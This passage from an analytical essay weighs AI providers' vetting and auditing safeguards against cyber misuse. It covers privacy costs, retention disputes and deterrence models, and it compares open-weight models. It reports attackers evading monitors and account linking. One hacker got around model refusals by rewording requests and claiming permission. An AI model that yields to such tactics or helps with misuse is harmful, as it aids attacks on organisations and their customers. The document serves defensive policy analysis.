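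Banning the group would not be enough, since its members would still know about the flaw. Users are safe only once they have installed a patch. Suppose the provider takes one week to find the research, the manufacturer takes three weeks to write a patch, and users take two weeks to install it. Users would then be protected after six weeks, which would stop an attacker who waits seven weeks but not one who strikes in the second. The same group had also built working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and was already trying to use them against government organizations. Much of the time for repairing those appliances quietly had therefore passed.

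Stolen passwords and session tokens are somewhere in between, because their owners can cancel them. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, the extortion collective, copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. An analyst who noticed after ten hours could have stopped the rest of the theft and warned the organizations to cancel the tokens already taken. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported a shorter attack, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A daily review would probably have found that attack only after it was over. The passwords could still have been changed, but the attacker might already have used them to open private files.

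Auditing protects better against slow research than against rapid theft. When a model can run a whole break-in by itself, vetting and real-time blocking have to provide more of the protection.

### How far each safeguard makes up for the other

If vetting and auditing had entirely separate weaknesses, a provider could cover them by using both. With vetting records, an auditor could tell which sessions came from the same person, and could also catch approved users who misused their access.

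This works best for an approved user who stays on the same account. If an employee of the security firm hired by the online shop starts probing a hospital, the probing will stand out against months of the firm's earlier work. But if the employee attacks another online shop, the records will look much like the firm's normal work, and the provider may have no reason to question it.

Verified identities also help with misuse spread over several accounts. Isak and Dressman designed their monitor on the assumption that each attacker has only one user ID. That assumption is much more realistic if the provider ties every account to a verified person and notices when the same person applies twice. The provider then no longer has to guess from the wording of two conversations whether the same person wrote both.

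Borrowed identities are for sale, which makes identity a poor guide to which sessions belong together among the general public. It is still a fairly good guide in the tiers with the fewest restrictions on the model. At the lowest price that Antipov reported, 20 accounts would cost 7,000 yuan, or about $1,000, which a gang that demands millions in ransom could easily afford. The accounts on sale were ordinary ones, however. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires proof of testing work, so an attacker who wanted 20 unconnected identities at that level would need 20 organizations that could supply that proof.

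Auditing can sometimes find links between accounts that vetting missed. In the February case, Anthropic connected fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other technical traces, and attributed some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But these campaigns sent millions of requests, and a small group of hackers would leave far fewer traces. Sun and colleagues' result applies to accounts that a provider still cannot link after using all such evidence.

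Credential theft does more damage to the combination of vetting and auditing, because the provider then records the thief's requests under the customer's name, mixed in with the customer's own. If the customer is a vetted security firm, an analyst may be inclined to dismiss a flag because the firm is allowed to write attack code. The firm's history, which normally helps an auditor judge its requests, can also make the thief's requests look legitimate.

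How quickly an auditor notices stolen access depends largely on how the thief uses it. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reported findings from Google and its incident-response company Mandiant. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. In several others, they turned on AI services that the victim had never used, so any activity on them was abnormal. By contrast, the hacktivist who mixed attacks with the owners' traffic continued for a month.

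Verified identity helps once an audit raises suspicion, because the provider can ask the customer whether it made the requests. A firm that has lost its key has good reason to answer truthfully. A dishonest insider might answer for the firm, so the provider should contact someone other than the person using the account.

Some account rules also limit the damage before anyone notices a theft. Kirk's team had not seen passkeys, login credentials that are hard to share or create in bulk, in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked. Anthropic limits vetted organizations' API keys to seven days. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, so under that limit they would have had to steal at least two more. But they would still have had up to a week with each key, and some of their break-ins took only a few hours.

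## What does each safeguard cost in privacy?

To pass vetting, users hand over a passport, a selfie and some details of their work, usually once. Auditing exposes more over time, because a provider's records can include everything users show the model, such as source code, unpatched flaws and clients' secrets. Large companies have objected to this exposure, and since August OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced ways to reduce it for them. Independent researchers have not been given similar options and usually face the full loss of privacy from both safeguards.

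### What vetting collects

Both companies send applicants to Persona, the identity-checking firm. In Anthropic's program, Persona collects and keeps pictures of the applicant's ID and face. Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's platform but don't copy them. Anthropic calls itself the "data controller", a term in European privacy law for whoever decides how to use personal data and how long to keep it. Its contract allows Persona to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, though valid legal demands can force disclosure to others.

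In July 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy also began to cover facial geometry templates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A template consists of measurements that let software recognize the same face in another picture. OpenAI combines an ID check with other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, for individuals who want its cyber models, Biometric Update reported.

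Applicants can't easily find out when Persona will delete their data. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page gave no specific period and referred to Persona's own limits and applicable law. In a forum thread, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user who had read Persona's terms concluded that Persona deletes face scans after three years at most, and presumed that it keeps IDs indefinitely. The user also found that Persona's business customers can retrieve IDs through its API, which suggests that OpenAI could see them too. OpenAI has not confirmed this reading of the terms, and it may be out of date.

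Using an outside firm keeps passport scans off the provider's systems but gathers many companies' scans in one place. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about this kind of concentration, as ID Tech noted. Persona supplies age checks for ChatGPT and for the gaming platform Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A serious breach at Persona could expose the personal data of applicants to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programs.

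Little is public about how well Persona protects the data. Anthropic mentions encryption and a contractual duty to use industry-standard security controls. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a February post on OpenAI's developer forum, repeated a claim by security researchers that they had found 53 megabytes of Persona's source code unprotected on a government server. The post is weak evidence because it relied on a summary written by an AI model. Leaked source code would not itself expose users' passports, but it can help an attacker look for a way to reach them.

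A breach of identity data would do lasting harm, because people can replace a passport but not their face. Criminals could also use a list of approved applicants to find accounts worth stealing.

Organizations also give Anthropic information about their work. A testing firm may submit a client reference or a redacted test report, and a careless redaction could reveal a client's weaknesses. Because the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, it presumably learns which critical systems the applicants test and which techniques they want to use. Testers at a foreign electric utility might reasonably hesitate to share this information.

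A provider can collect less personal data when it needs to know less about its users. According to Persona's marketing material, OpenAI wanted to keep prohibited users out of its services, but asking everyone for ID "seemed excessive", so it screened users against sanctions lists. That check would be too weak for a model that writes exploits, but it may be enough for one that doesn't. *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) argues for systems in which third parties receive and store less of the applicant's data.

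### What auditing collects

When the security firm tests the online shop's website, the provider's log could contain the shop's name, a description of the password-reset flaw and a working script to exploit it. It might also contain details of customer accounts that the tester opened to prove the attack worked. Anyone who stole the log that day could attack the shop without an AI model.

Suppose an audit log contains a script that exploits a flaw in a shop's system, along with details about the shop's customers. The script becomes useless once the shop repairs the flaw, but the customers' details still need to be kept private. The customers never agreed to any AI company's terms, and the shop may not have either. Vetting mostly affects the privacy of the applicants themselves, whereas an audit log can expose people who don't know it exists.

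When customers use Anthropic's Mythos-class models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the cloud company keeps the 30 days of records that Anthropic requires. Anthropic says none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The log makes it hard for reviewers to snoop secretly, but customers still must trust Anthropic's judgment about which conversations need reading. Eligible organizations can also use their own encryption keys and see records of who accessed their data.

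According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company can retain the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. This matters most to penetration testers, because monitors often flag ordinary testing.

Suppose a testing firm runs 20 sessions a day and the monitor flags 5% of them, or one a day. Under the 30-day rule, the provider would hold about 570 unflagged sessions at any time. If it kept every flagged session for two years, it would eventually hold 730 flagged sessions. These would outnumber the unflagged ones and include much of the firm's most dangerous work. A provider could reduce this loss of privacy by deleting the record of a session soon after a reviewer dismisses its flag.

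Providers also keep some data under ZDR agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the conversations themselves. Some features need to store data, including batch processing, which keeps it for 29 days, and file uploads, which remain until they expire or the customer deletes them. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block these features, so a developer could upload a client's source code without realizing that their company's ZDR agreement doesn't cover it. OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

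### The dispute over 30 days

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, to catch attacks that show up only across many requests. It promised not to train models on the retained data without the customer's permission. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A business could keep zero retention for its older models by turning on retention only in a separate workspace for the new ones.

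Many customers agreed with the security argument but couldn't accept the rule. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to add it to their list of trusted data vendors, notify their own customers and revise contracts. Some were also bound by laws or professional rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, confidential financial information and drug-safety reports. Many customers told Anthropic that if a person had to review flagged conversations, it should be one of the customer's own employees.

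In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that data retention would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic still considered retention essential.

About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing and said it intended to keep offering ZDR. It was testing the system with early customers, reportedly including Microsoft and Databricks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

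Anthropic changed course on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, and had consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the 100 largest US companies. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. The retention rule still applied to businesses that didn't qualify.

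The episode shows that competition can limit how much data a provider collects, at least from customers who are able to leave, but it doesn't show that 30 days was too long. As Help Net Security pointed out, Anthropic argued that it needed to store data for a meaningful time but never explained why that time should be 30 days. A patient attacker can exploit any limit by spacing out sessions. If the thief who wants the shop's customer accounts ran three sessions 16 days apart, the provider would have deleted the first one two days before the third began, unless something had flagged it.

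### Two ways to audit without reading

Both systems let software compare stored conversations that the provider's staff can't read. When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which describes the problem without including prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves the case and looks up the conversations in its own storage. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says the team then reports back to Anthropic.

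Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also receives a signal when the software finds something, and can act on it without waiting for the customer's report.

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's own cloud storage | Systems the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage |
| Encryption keys | The customer can hold them | The customer controls them when OpenAI stores the data |
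| What a flag contains | A Safety Case without prompts or answers, sent to the customer | A full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who investigates | The customer's security team, which reports back | The customer, who can choose to share content; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Availability | Public beta for eligible customers since November 23, 2026 | Testing with early customers in August; wider rollout planned for September |

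EFS is available through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that on Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and for staff to handle the alerts. They also lose some features. For instance, they can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch processing under EFS.

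OpenAI's progress is less clear. In August, it said it planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December, neither appears to have drawn public notice, though OpenAI may have dealt with customers privately. Without the paper, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the system can find patterns across conversations while keeping their content from OpenAI's staff.

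Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the companies differed in August over who keeps the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, he said, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has adopted OpenAI's position and perhaps gone further, since it depends on the customer to find out what happened.

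### How private are these systems?

EFS requires the customer to keep conversations that, under the older form of zero data retention (ZDR), nobody had to keep after the model had answered. An intruder who breaks into the customer's cloud account may therefore find a record that would not previously have existed. Anthropic promised "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" when it announced EFS, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but that promise is too strong. Anthropic's own documentation separates the two arrangements, calling the older one "Legacy ZDR".

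Software also has to read the conversations. The promise that no person at the provider will see the content is valuable, but customers need some way to check it. A provider that controls the software could in principle change what the software looks for. For example, it could start flagging companies that are preparing a merger, and each flag would then reveal a business secret even if it quoted nothing from the conversation.

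Engineers have partial solutions to this. Tetali, who leads a privacy engineering team at OpenAI, discusses two in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Remote attestation lets a customer confirm which program is running there. Together they could show that the monitor is the version the customer agreed to. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the remaining problems. Updates are difficult because the provider has to change its monitor whenever attackers change their methods, and customers would have to examine each new version or trust the provider again.

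EFS also makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from attacks. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content, and nobody uses it to train classifiers. If a criminal tries a new technique with a key stolen from a bank, the bank's security team may see how it worked, but Anthropic will learn only what the bank reports. Other customers could remain exposed to the same technique for longer.

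The system works badly when the attacker is the customer or one of its employees, and how badly depends partly on the customer's size. A large bank can separate the people who use the model from those who investigate alerts, so an employee who misuses it has to get past a colleague. In the six-person security firm hired by the online shop, the person reviewing an alert might well be the one who caused it. If the owner is dishonest, an alert would mainly warn her that the software had detected something. OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can suspend the account. But the signal won't show whether the firm had permission for the test, so OpenAI would have to ask the firm or risk punishing legitimate work.

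Neither system covers consumer plans. OpenAI's applies to eligible business and API customers, and ZDR was never available on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR on its Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plans. An independent researcher can get Defense Access on a Pro plan only by giving Persona an ID and letting Anthropic keep the conversations, whereas an employee of a large bank may be able to do the same work while the records stay inside the bank.

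### When vetting pays for privacy

The providers use vetting and auditing together for most users, and one in place of the other for some. Anthropic requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program so that it can watch for misuse. Passing the vetting there brings more monitoring, since approved users face fewer automatic blocks and Anthropic has more reason to check what they do.

Organizations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the program's models with ZDR for internal work. Anthropic gives up the stored record of their use and relies more on knowing who they are and on real-time blocking. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption as a temporary step toward EFS for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

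That reason is based on need and gives little information about risk. A hospital's strict confidentiality duties don't make its staff less likely to misuse a model or its API keys harder to steal. The exemption is easier to justify because it covers only a company's own internal applications, where Anthropic at least knows which organization is responsible for the users. Anthropic requires retention for customer-facing security products, whose users it hasn't checked.

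In April 2026, OpenAI warned that it might limit zero data retention (ZDR) for its more permissive models, especially where it knows least about the users, which suggests a similar exchange. Private Safety Processing might let OpenAI avoid those limits, but its August announcement promised ZDR for frontier models in general and did not mention the cyber models.

The online shop's security firm would probably gain little from an exemption. Testing the shop's website counts as external use, so the firm should expect Anthropic to retain records of that work even if the firm's internal work qualifies for ZDR. The shop's unrepaired flaws would then have less protection than the firm's own code. Before the test begins, the firm should tell the shop which AI provider will hold the records and for how long. The shop may want to consider this when choosing a tester.

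### Anonymous research

Security researchers often publish under pseudonyms, and some have good reason to. A company may threaten to sue whoever reveals a flaw in its product. Someone studying spyware that their own government uses may face arrest. If a provider requires a passport before allowing such work and then stores the prompts, it creates a file that connects a named person to an investigation. Researchers may avoid sensitive subjects because that file exists, even if nobody ever asks for it.

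The usual reply is that anonymity helps attackers equally. A provider that can't identify its users has nobody to question about a suspicious session and can't easily stop a banned user from coming back. Researchers can also remain anonymous to the public and to the companies they study even if the provider knows their names.

This reply works fairly well against the threat of a lawsuit, because a software maker would normally need a court's help to get the researcher's name. It works less well against a government, because identity records and retained conversations are both subject to valid legal demands. The researcher's safety depends on which governments can make such demands of the provider or Persona, and applicants have little control over that.

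Individuals can't get the tiers for building exploits even if they show a passport, so the identity requirement only denies anonymous researchers the lower tier, which helps with malware analysis and with confirming suspected flaws. They can still use general models to review code, or run an open-weight model that leaves no record with any provider. But someone investigating government spyware needs to analyze malware, and an open-weight model may be less capable.

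It is technically possible for a provider to vet researchers without learning their names. A trusted body, such as a university or a digital-rights group, could check a researcher's passport and issue a cryptographic credential that the provider could verify. If each person received only one credential, the provider could still link that person's sessions and ban that person for misuse. The trusted body could keep a sealed record of the names and open it only in serious cases, though a court might order it opened in others. People could still sell their credentials, as some already sell verified accounts. Both companies currently require individuals to show their ID to Persona instead.

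Dropping the identity check would not by itself make researchers anonymous. Payment details and internet addresses can identify them, and so can their prompts, if they paste in their own unpublished code or an email from a source. A provider that replaced vetting with longer retention of usage records might learn more about a researcher worried about privacy than it would have from a passport.

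## Which safeguard deters attackers more?

Neither safeguard deters much by itself, because punishing an attacker requires both noticing the attack and knowing who is behind it. Together they can make an attack too risky for someone the police can arrest. They do little to deter a hacker with government protection, and some of the attackers they deter will switch to a model that no provider monitors.

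### Certainty and severity

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's account, people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. If the offense brings an income of Y and punishment costs the offender f, its expected utility (the average satisfaction, weighted by probability) is:

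p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, and U converts an income into the satisfaction a person gets from it.

Raising either the chance of punishment or its severity makes an offense less attractive, and which works better depends on how offenders feel about risk. Suppose they face a 10% chance of losing $500. Doubling either the chance or the loss raises the average loss from $50 to $100, but doubling the chance would do more to deter someone who likes risk. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and punish them harshly, because catching more means spending more on police and courts.

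The evidence doesn't favor that policy. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Among Californians with two convictions for serious crimes, the threat of at least 25 years in prison for a third cut arrests by about 20%, but the cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

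Some penalty is still necessary. In a randomized trial, the threat of a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that the penalty must be unpleasant but need not be draconian. People who are arrested can also lose their reputation or livelihood, whatever the court decides.

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Department of Justice summary of Nagin's work, says that offenders respond to how likely they think they are to get caught, and often know little about the penalties. A provider that audits in secret may therefore catch attackers without deterring any. Publishing reports on the groups it has banned, as Anthropic does, could help deter attackers, even if the reports also teach them something about the provider's methods.

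### A model for AI misuse

When police arrest a burglar, they have detected a crime, identified a suspect and brought that person within reach of a court. On the internet, a provider may detect an attack without knowing who is responsible, or know the attacker's name but be unable to bring him to court because he lives in a country that won't extradite him.

A simple adaptation of Becker's model separates these steps. An attacker goes ahead if:

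gain > d × a × r × s

- d is the chance that someone detects the misuse
- a is the chance that investigators then attribute it to a real person
- r is the chance that this person is within reach of punishment
- s is what the punishment costs the attacker, in the same units as the gain

Auditing mainly raises d, and vetting mainly raises a. In the following invented example, the attacker stands to gain 100 and would lose 1,000 if punished.

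| Safeguards | d | a | r | Expected loss | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| Vetting alone | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 240 | No |
| Both, against a protected state hacker | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 9.6 | Yes |

The factors multiply because an attacker escapes punishment if any one step fails. Under auditing alone, the provider would detect 600 of 1,000 attacks, investigators would trace 60 of those to a person, and the authorities could punish 30. Under vetting alone, the numbers would be 50, 40 and 20. With both safeguards, they would be 600, 480 and 240.

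Auditing deters slightly more than vetting here, but only because of the numbers chosen, and neither alone comes close to outweighing the attacker's gain. A more reliable result is that each safeguard is worth more when the other is in place. With neither (d at 0.05 and a at 0.1), the attacker's expected loss is 2.5. Auditing alone raises it by 27.5, vetting alone by 17.5, and both together by 237.5.

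The combination can also tolerate many mistakes, because the attack would still not be worthwhile if investigators could identify only 34% of the attackers they detected, instead of 80%. But an attacker with stolen credentials or a borrowed passport might reduce that figure to 10% again, which would return the expected loss to 30.

The state hacker's punishment would have to exceed 10,400 to outweigh the gain. Legislatures and courts set criminal penalties, so a provider can't arrange that and has to rely on keeping such hackers out or interrupting their work.

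The formula also implies that a 10% increase in any of the four factors deters equally well, which is probably wrong. Nagin sees no reason why equal changes at different stages should have equal effects, and NIJ reports no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. The research supports raising the chance of arrest (roughly d × a × r) rather than raising s. It does not show which of those three factors matters most to a hacker, and most of the studies concern offline crime.

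### What the model leaves out

In practice, both safeguards can reduce the attacker's gain. If auditing stopped half of all attacks before they paid off, the average gain would fall from 100 to 50, which would still exceed the expected loss of 30. Vetting can reduce the gain by making an attacker pay in advance. An attacker who had to spend 90 on a front company and certified staff would gain only 10, so an expected loss of 20 would deter them. Vetting also stops some attackers who aren't deterred, by rejecting their applications.

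Many attackers want something other than money. Becker counts psychological rewards as part of an offender's income, so his model can include a hacktivist who wants to embarrass a political party. But a provider has no good way to estimate how much the hacktivist values that. Hackers who work for a government may also have little choice about whether to attack.

Repeated attacks raise the risk of punishment, but not enough for auditing alone to deter the attacker. If each attack carried an independent 3% chance of punishment, someone who planned ten would have about a 26% chance of being punished at least once. The expected loss would be about 260, against a gain of up to 1,000.

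### Penalties in practice

A ban is the easiest penalty to impose, because the provider needs neither the attacker's name nor a court. If b is the attacker's loss from a ban, the expected loss becomes d × (b + a × r × s). For an ordinary account, b is small, since an attacker can buy a replacement cheaply. A vetted security firm that is banned loses a tool its staff depend on, the time it spent qualifying, and perhaps some clients.

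Vetting therefore increases the severity of punishment as well as the chance of attribution, at least for people with a reputation to protect. It should deter an approved firm's own employees most, because a thief who has taken over the firm's account loses nothing when the firm's reputation is damaged.

Providers also refer cases to the authorities, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign and the ShinyHunters break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many referrals lead to arrests or convictions. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether r is closer to 0.5 or 0.02 for the typical attacker, and attackers may not know either.

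Investigators sometimes identify an attacker without help from vetting. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young hacker living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. He had edited his résumé on a hacked server he was using for the attacks, and the security firm OALABS found his full name, education history and LinkedIn profile there. Uren reports no arrest, so it is unclear whether the identification led to any punishment.

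Punishment is more likely when a crime requires someone to be physically present. The organizer of a scheme to send fraudulent text messages in London received 48 months in prison in 2026, but he depended on another man to drive the equipment around the city. Someone who attacks through an AI model can stay in a country where the police have no interest in the case.

### Rules before the act and liability after it

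Economists have studied a similar choice in the control of accidents. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, final version 1984) compares regulation, which sets rules for behavior in advance, with liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. Vetting resembles regulation, and auditing supplies the evidence for liability. The comparison is loose because most cyber misuse is deliberate, but Shavell's four considerations are all relevant to cyber misuse.

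Auditing, like liability, has an advantage when users understand the risks of their work better than the provider does, because they can choose their own precautions. A penetration tester knows which systems the client has authorized and which might crash, and the provider usually knows neither. This advantage applies to honest users, whereas criminals use their knowledge to avoid detection.

Liability is too weak a threat to people who cannot pay for the damage they cause, which favors vetting. A person with $10,000 stands to lose no more money by causing $10 million of damage than by causing $10,000 of it. The threat of prison can make up some of the difference for criminals. But the problem also affects honest firms. A six-person security firm that accidentally disabled an online shop's payment system could owe more than it is worth.

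People take less care if they expect nobody to sue them. Attackers who are anonymous or abroad have good reason to expect that, which is probably the strongest argument for vetting. Low values of a and r in the deterrence model represent the same problem.

Liability has low administrative costs when harm is rare, because people go to court only after something has gone wrong, whereas a provider has to vet every applicant. Auditing has only part of this advantage, because investigators look only at suspicious cases but the provider must still pay to record and score every session.

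Shavell concluded that society should leave typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health or the environment. By the same reasoning, a provider would vet users who want to build exploits and rely on auditing for those who want their code reviewed. The access tiers at both companies roughly follow this pattern.

Using both safeguards is often better than choosing one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using regulation and liability together is generally advantageous because they have different weaknesses. Regulators don't know how much risk each person poses, so they require too much of some people and too little of others. Liability adjusts to the harm each person causes, but some people can't pay damages and others are never sued.

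Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also argued for joint use, but for a different reason. Under negligence law, a firm pays for an accident only if a court decides afterwards that it took too little care, and the firm can't be sure how much care the court will require. An earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), has the firm choose its level of care, x, to minimize:

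C(x) + R(x) × A(x)

C is the cost of taking care, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the chance that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. Extra care reduces the expected cost of accidents, but the firm ignores some of this benefit because it may not have to pay for them. Extra care also reduces the chance of blame, which can lead the firm to take more precautions than the accidents justify. Either effect can be larger, so uncertainty about what a court will decide may make firms too careless or too careful.

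A minimum standard set in advance can correct the carelessness. Kolstad and colleagues found that when firms also face liability, the standard should be lower than if it were the only safeguard. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a comment on the Kolstad article, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

The theory implies that good auditing should let an AI provider ask less of applicants, which would help small firms that struggle with the paperwork. A security firm can't be sure how a provider will judge a test that strays slightly beyond the agreed targets. A few clear requirements, such as written permission and short-lived API keys, would prevent the worst carelessness, and the prospect of an audit would encourage firms to do more where the risk is high. But the theory concerns firms that cause harm by accident, so it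 is little help in deciding how strictly to screen for thieves.

### Do deterred attackers stop or move?

In Becker's account, an offender compares a crime with the best alternative, which may be the same crime committed with another AI model. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example could gain 60 by using an open-weight model, with no provider to detect the misuse. For simplicity, ignore the risk that the victim or the police catch the attacker.

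With auditing alone, the attacker still does better with the provider's model, because a gain of 100 minus an expected loss of 30 leaves 70, compared with 60 from the open-weight model. With both safeguards, the attacker would expect to lose 140, so they are deterred and switch to the open-weight model. They still gain 60, so the safeguards have prevented only 40% of the gain. If open-weight models improved until they were worth 75, auditing alone would drive the attacker away, but it would prevent only 25% of the gain. Better open-weight models therefore make a provider's safeguards look more effective to the provider, while reducing how much of the attacker's gain they prevent.

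How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far such models lag behind closed ones, which only their providers can run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. A long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

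A large gap in test scores can close quickly. NIST published the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's files. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

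By November, anyone could download its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic released in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42.

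There were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better than Mythos 5, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. Neither model completed AISI's hardest test, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. Closed models are therefore still ahead, so vetting their users can still limit who gets the strongest capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organization, found a similar gap in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

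AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much as Anthropic did in describing Project Glasswing. An organization that takes a year to install patches gains little from a head start of a few months. A defender whom the provider wrongly rejects also gains little, which wastes some of the time that vetting provides. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed capabilities to become available in open-weight models in 2027.

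Uren thinks governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that routine hacking no longer needs the best models, and that the hacker in Addis Ababa could have done as well with an open-weight one. The closed models' safeguards hardly slowed the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his answer by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. If attackers can get what they need elsewhere, vetting mostly delays defenders.

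Criminals kept stealing Claude API keys in 2026 even though they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, which suggests that switching still has drawbacks for attackers. They may have wanted the better model, or not wanted to run their own. Attackers can also switch to other providers, and the hacker in Addis Ababa was already using two.

Police operations against malware services offer a rough comparison. Uren describes how criminals moved to Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, after police disrupted its competitors, and then had to move again when police took it down in November 2025. Each move took time and effort because they had to rebuild their methods. Several of the disrupted services returned within six months, but sellers became more suspicious of their customers. Switching AI models is probably easier, since an attacker can give much the same instructions to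 a new one.

Uren's argument is strongest for capabilities that open-weight models already have, while AISI's is strongest for capabilities they still lack. If open-weight models continue to lag, vetting can delay attackers' access to each new generation of capabilities by several months. But once open-weight models have caught up, continued restrictions burden defenders while protecting very little. Providers could limit that burden by reviewing their access tiers whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

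## What happened when banks, cloud providers and sellers of hacking tools used these safeguards?

AI providers have been vetting security teams for less than a year, which is too short a time to show how well vetting works. Banks have checked and reported on their customers for decades, and the resulting records have done more to help investigators than to prevent money laundering. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool for penetration testers, vetted its buyers, but criminals copied the tool and used it for years. A US rule would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but the government does not appear to have finished it.

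### How banks came to do both

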